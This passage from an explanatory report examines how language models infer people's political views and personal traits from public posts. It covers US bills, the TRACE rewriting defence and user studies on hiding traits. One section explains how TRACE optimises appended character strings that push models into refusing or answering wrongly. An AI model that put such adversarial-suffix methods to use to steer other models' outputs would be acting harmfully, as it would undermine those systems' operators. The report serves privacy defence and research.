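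It is also less clear than in Europe that the rule covers guesses. A file of someone's posts clearly describes how they spoke, but a label such as "probably Democratic" on its own describes an opinion they may never have expressed. An agency could argue that the label doesn't record the exercise of any right, and the courts don't seem to have settled this. The United States also has no general federal privacy law that would stop a private company from making the guess and selling it.

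### Bills and proposals in Congress

None of the 2026 proposals would simply prohibit guessing a citizen's beliefs from public posts. *Stop the Chill*, published in October by the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, comes closest. It asks Congress to bar any law enforcement agency that receives federal money from buying or using AI for sentiment analysis of whole populations' online speech. Tying the ban to funding would extend it to most local police. The group stresses that such monitoring has targeted both the left and the right, and cites a US Postal Service program that followed right-leaning accounts on Parler and Telegram in 2021.

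The wording has gaps, though. An agency working from a list of 5,000 names is not scanning a whole population, and asking a model for someone's ideology is not quite sentiment analysis. Much of the documented government profiling started from a list.

*Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* (Office of Rep. Harriet Hageman, 2026) announces a bill that would let citizens sue federal employees who use AI to violate their First Amendment rights. The Supreme Court has refused to allow most such suits without a statute, so the bill would fill a gap. But it targets censorship rather than profiling. A person would have to learn that an agency had profiled them, and then show that the profile led to a violation.

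Other measures concern access to private data. Tech Policy Press' *February 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes a bipartisan Senate bill seeking warrant protections in the debate over Section 702, the law that lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June, but collection was expected to continue under existing certifications until March 2027, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Also in June, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that police conduct a search when they make Google hand over the locations of phones near a crime scene. Public posts have not had this protection, since anyone can read them.

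### How a tool rewrites a text

People whom the law doesn't protect can try to change what they publish. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* describes TRACE, a recent four-step tool that uses language models to infer personal attributes from a text and then rewrite it to make them harder to infer.

1. A small open-weight model reads the text together with a question about one trait, such as "Where does the writer live?" Just before it answers, the program records how much attention the model is giving to each piece of the text. It adds up the weights for the pieces of each word, and keeps the words with the highest totals.
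2. A stronger model guesses the trait and explains its reasoning step by step, pointing to the clues it used.
3. A rewriting model receives the text, the list of words and the explanation, and changes the parts that gave the writer away.
4. The attacking model tries again on the new version, and the cycle repeats.

Applied to politics, the tool might take the comment about an electric vehicle losing range in the cold, pick out "electric" and "Rivian", and explain that Democrats mention both more often. The rewritten comment might say that the writer's car does badly in winter and that they plan to try another one. This removes the political clue, but it also removes the details that others on the forum need to give useful advice about the battery.

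The researchers tested TRACE on synthetic comments, which language models had written and labelled with eight traits. Without any defence, GPT-4o guessed the trait correctly 71.2% of the time on one dataset and 70.6% on another. When TRACE used GPT-4o to rewrite the comments, accuracy fell to 26.7% and 33.9%. Software that only masks names and other identifiers left accuracy at 56% and 62%.

Part of this success is due to the rewriting model. An earlier method also rewrites text in response to an attacker's guesses, but without the list of words or the detailed chain of reasoning. It cut GPT-4o's accuracy to 25.7% on the first dataset, slightly lower than TRACE did. On the second, accuracy was 41.9%, higher than with TRACE.

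The loss of meaning was moderate. A language model rated the rewritten texts for preserved meaning, readability and invented content. TRACE scored 86.7 out of 100 when GPT-4o did the rewriting and 80.8 with the older GPT-3.5, while the earlier method scored 88.3 with GPT-4o and 91.7 with GPT-3.5. These scores don't measure whether the person who wrote the comment would still want to post the rewritten version.

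How well rewriting worked depended on the trait. These are the results against Llama 2 13B.

| Trait | Guessed correctly, original text | Guessed correctly, after TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 84% | 15% |
| Gender | 79% | 53% |
| Location | 74% | 7% |
| Relationship status | 57% | 29% |
| Income | 51% | 41% |
| Occupation | 51% | 17% |
| Age | 36% | 24% |
| Education | 16% | 15% |

Text usually reveals a place through a few specific details, such as a landmark or a dish, and removing them leaves a model with thousands of possible towns. Random guesses about gender are right about half the time, so 53% accuracy is close to complete protection even though it looks like weak protection. Random guesses between two parties would also be right about half the time.

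### Making the model refuse

The tool's other component leaves the text alone and appends a string of characters to it. The string's only purpose is to make a model refuse. A program starts with a fragment of text, swaps a few pieces at random, and keeps whichever version makes a refusal most likely. It scores a string *s* by

*J*(*s*) = log *p*("I") + β × log *p*(refusal word, given "I"),

where *p*("I") is the probability that the model's answer begins with "I", the refusal words are "cannot" and "apologize", and β sets how much the second term counts. Because the program checks only the first two words of an answer, each trial is cheap, and it can run up to 10,000 of them.

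In the paper's main result, adding the strings to otherwise unchanged text cut the accuracy of Llama 2 7B from 53.7% to 1.7% and of Llama 3.1 8B from 57.1% to zero. A string tuned on three Llama models also worked on two smaller ones. Qwen 2.5 tended to answer even after refusing, so it needed strings that pushed it towards a wrong answer rather than a refusal.

The method needs access to the model's probabilities, so the researchers did not report results for GPT-4o or Gemini. Unlike rewriting, it also works only if the operator leaves the added strings in place. Anyone who noticed odd strings at the end of posts could delete them with one line of code, and might look more closely at the accounts that used them. If someone adapted the method to politics, a string that steers the model towards wrong answers could also cause a person with no strong views to be labelled an opponent.

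### Can people spot what gives them away?

People mostly can't hide personal traits from a model by rewriting their text. In *Beyond PII* (2025), Wang, Taft and colleagues showed 240 Americans short synthetic comments, each of which let a model infer one of eight traits. Participants rated how likely a model was to infer each trait, learned the answer, and then tried to rewrite the comment to hide the trait.

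Participants identified the revealing trait 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location and relationship status, at over 60%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. Only 8% got all four of their comments right, and 14% missed all four. Daily chatbot users did no better than people who rarely used chatbots. After seeing the answers, 28% of participants said they were not at all concerned about any of the four traits.

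Their rewrites blocked the inference in 28% of cases. ChatGPT, given a one-paragraph instruction, blocked it in 50%. Rescriber, a tool for removing personal details, blocked it in 24% of cases when it replaced details with placeholders and in 12% when it used vaguer terms. The Rescriber figures exclude comments in which it found nothing to change.

Models can infer personal details from the few clues that remain after anonymising. ChatGPT edited a comment about a ghost in Munich's Residenz palace, replacing the name with "a famous palace", but the model making the inferences still worked out the city, presumably from the executed monarch and the ornate halls. A participant prevented this by changing the monarch to a man and the palace to a local ghost story spot. When Rescriber replaced "my wife" with "a family member", the model inferred that the writer was probably of marrying age.

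Wang and colleagues sorted 124 of the participants' rewrites by strategy. Some used more than one.

| Strategy | Rewrites that used it | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording without changing the facts | 74 | 27 (36%) |
| Deleting the revealing words | 41 | 26 (63%) |
| Using a more general term | 24 | 16 (67%) |
| Adding ambiguity | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Adding false or irrelevant details | 12 | 7 (58%) |

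The success rates are inflated because the researchers tried to pick equal numbers of successful and failed rewrites for this analysis. The ranking is still useful for its main finding, that people most often reword a sentence but leave the clue in it. The gaps between the other four strategies are based on too few cases to mean much.

Successful rewrites usually stayed close to the original, with similarity scores of about 0.9 out of 1. Changing "MBA" to "my degree", for example, hid one writer's education while barely changing the text. But the participants were rewriting strangers' invented comments and already knew which trait to hide. Someone protecting their own posts would first have to work out what to hide.

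### Would rewriting hide political views?

Neither study answers this, since none of the eight traits is political or religious. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) proposes removing only the personal evidence that a text's purpose doesn't require, and checks the result by running the same inference prompt on the original and rewritten versions. That is a sensible aim, but the purpose of much political writing is to express a view. A tool could hide the politics of a post criticising the government only by removing the criticism, so someone who wants to publish the post needs to hide their name instead.

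Rewriting could help more with ordinary posts, but there are reasons to expect it to hide politics less well than location. Partisan signals are spread thinly over vocabulary, tastes and subjects, so there may be no single word to replace. The best results in Lee and colleagues' study also came from the few texts about which GPT-4o was most confident, and a defence has to catch nearly all of those. If a rewrite hides a trait half the time, as ChatGPT's did, the chance of hiding it in all three of a person's revealing posts is about one in eight, assuming that the failures are independent. Rewriting new posts also leaves old ones unchanged, and somebody may already have copied those.

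Researchers could test this directly on Lee and colleagues' data. They would rewrite all the Reddit users' comments with TRACE, rerun the user-level guesses, and report how far the macro F1 fell from 0.799 towards 0.5. They should also ask the original writers, or at least members of the same forums, whether the rewritten comments keep their original meaning.

Using such a tool also means trusting whoever runs the rewriting model. TRACE sent each original comment to OpenAI's models. That risk may be acceptable for an American hiding their age, but an Iranian hiding their politics would be safer running a rewriting model on their own computer. Small open-weight models make this possible, though they also let a security service avoid company rules.
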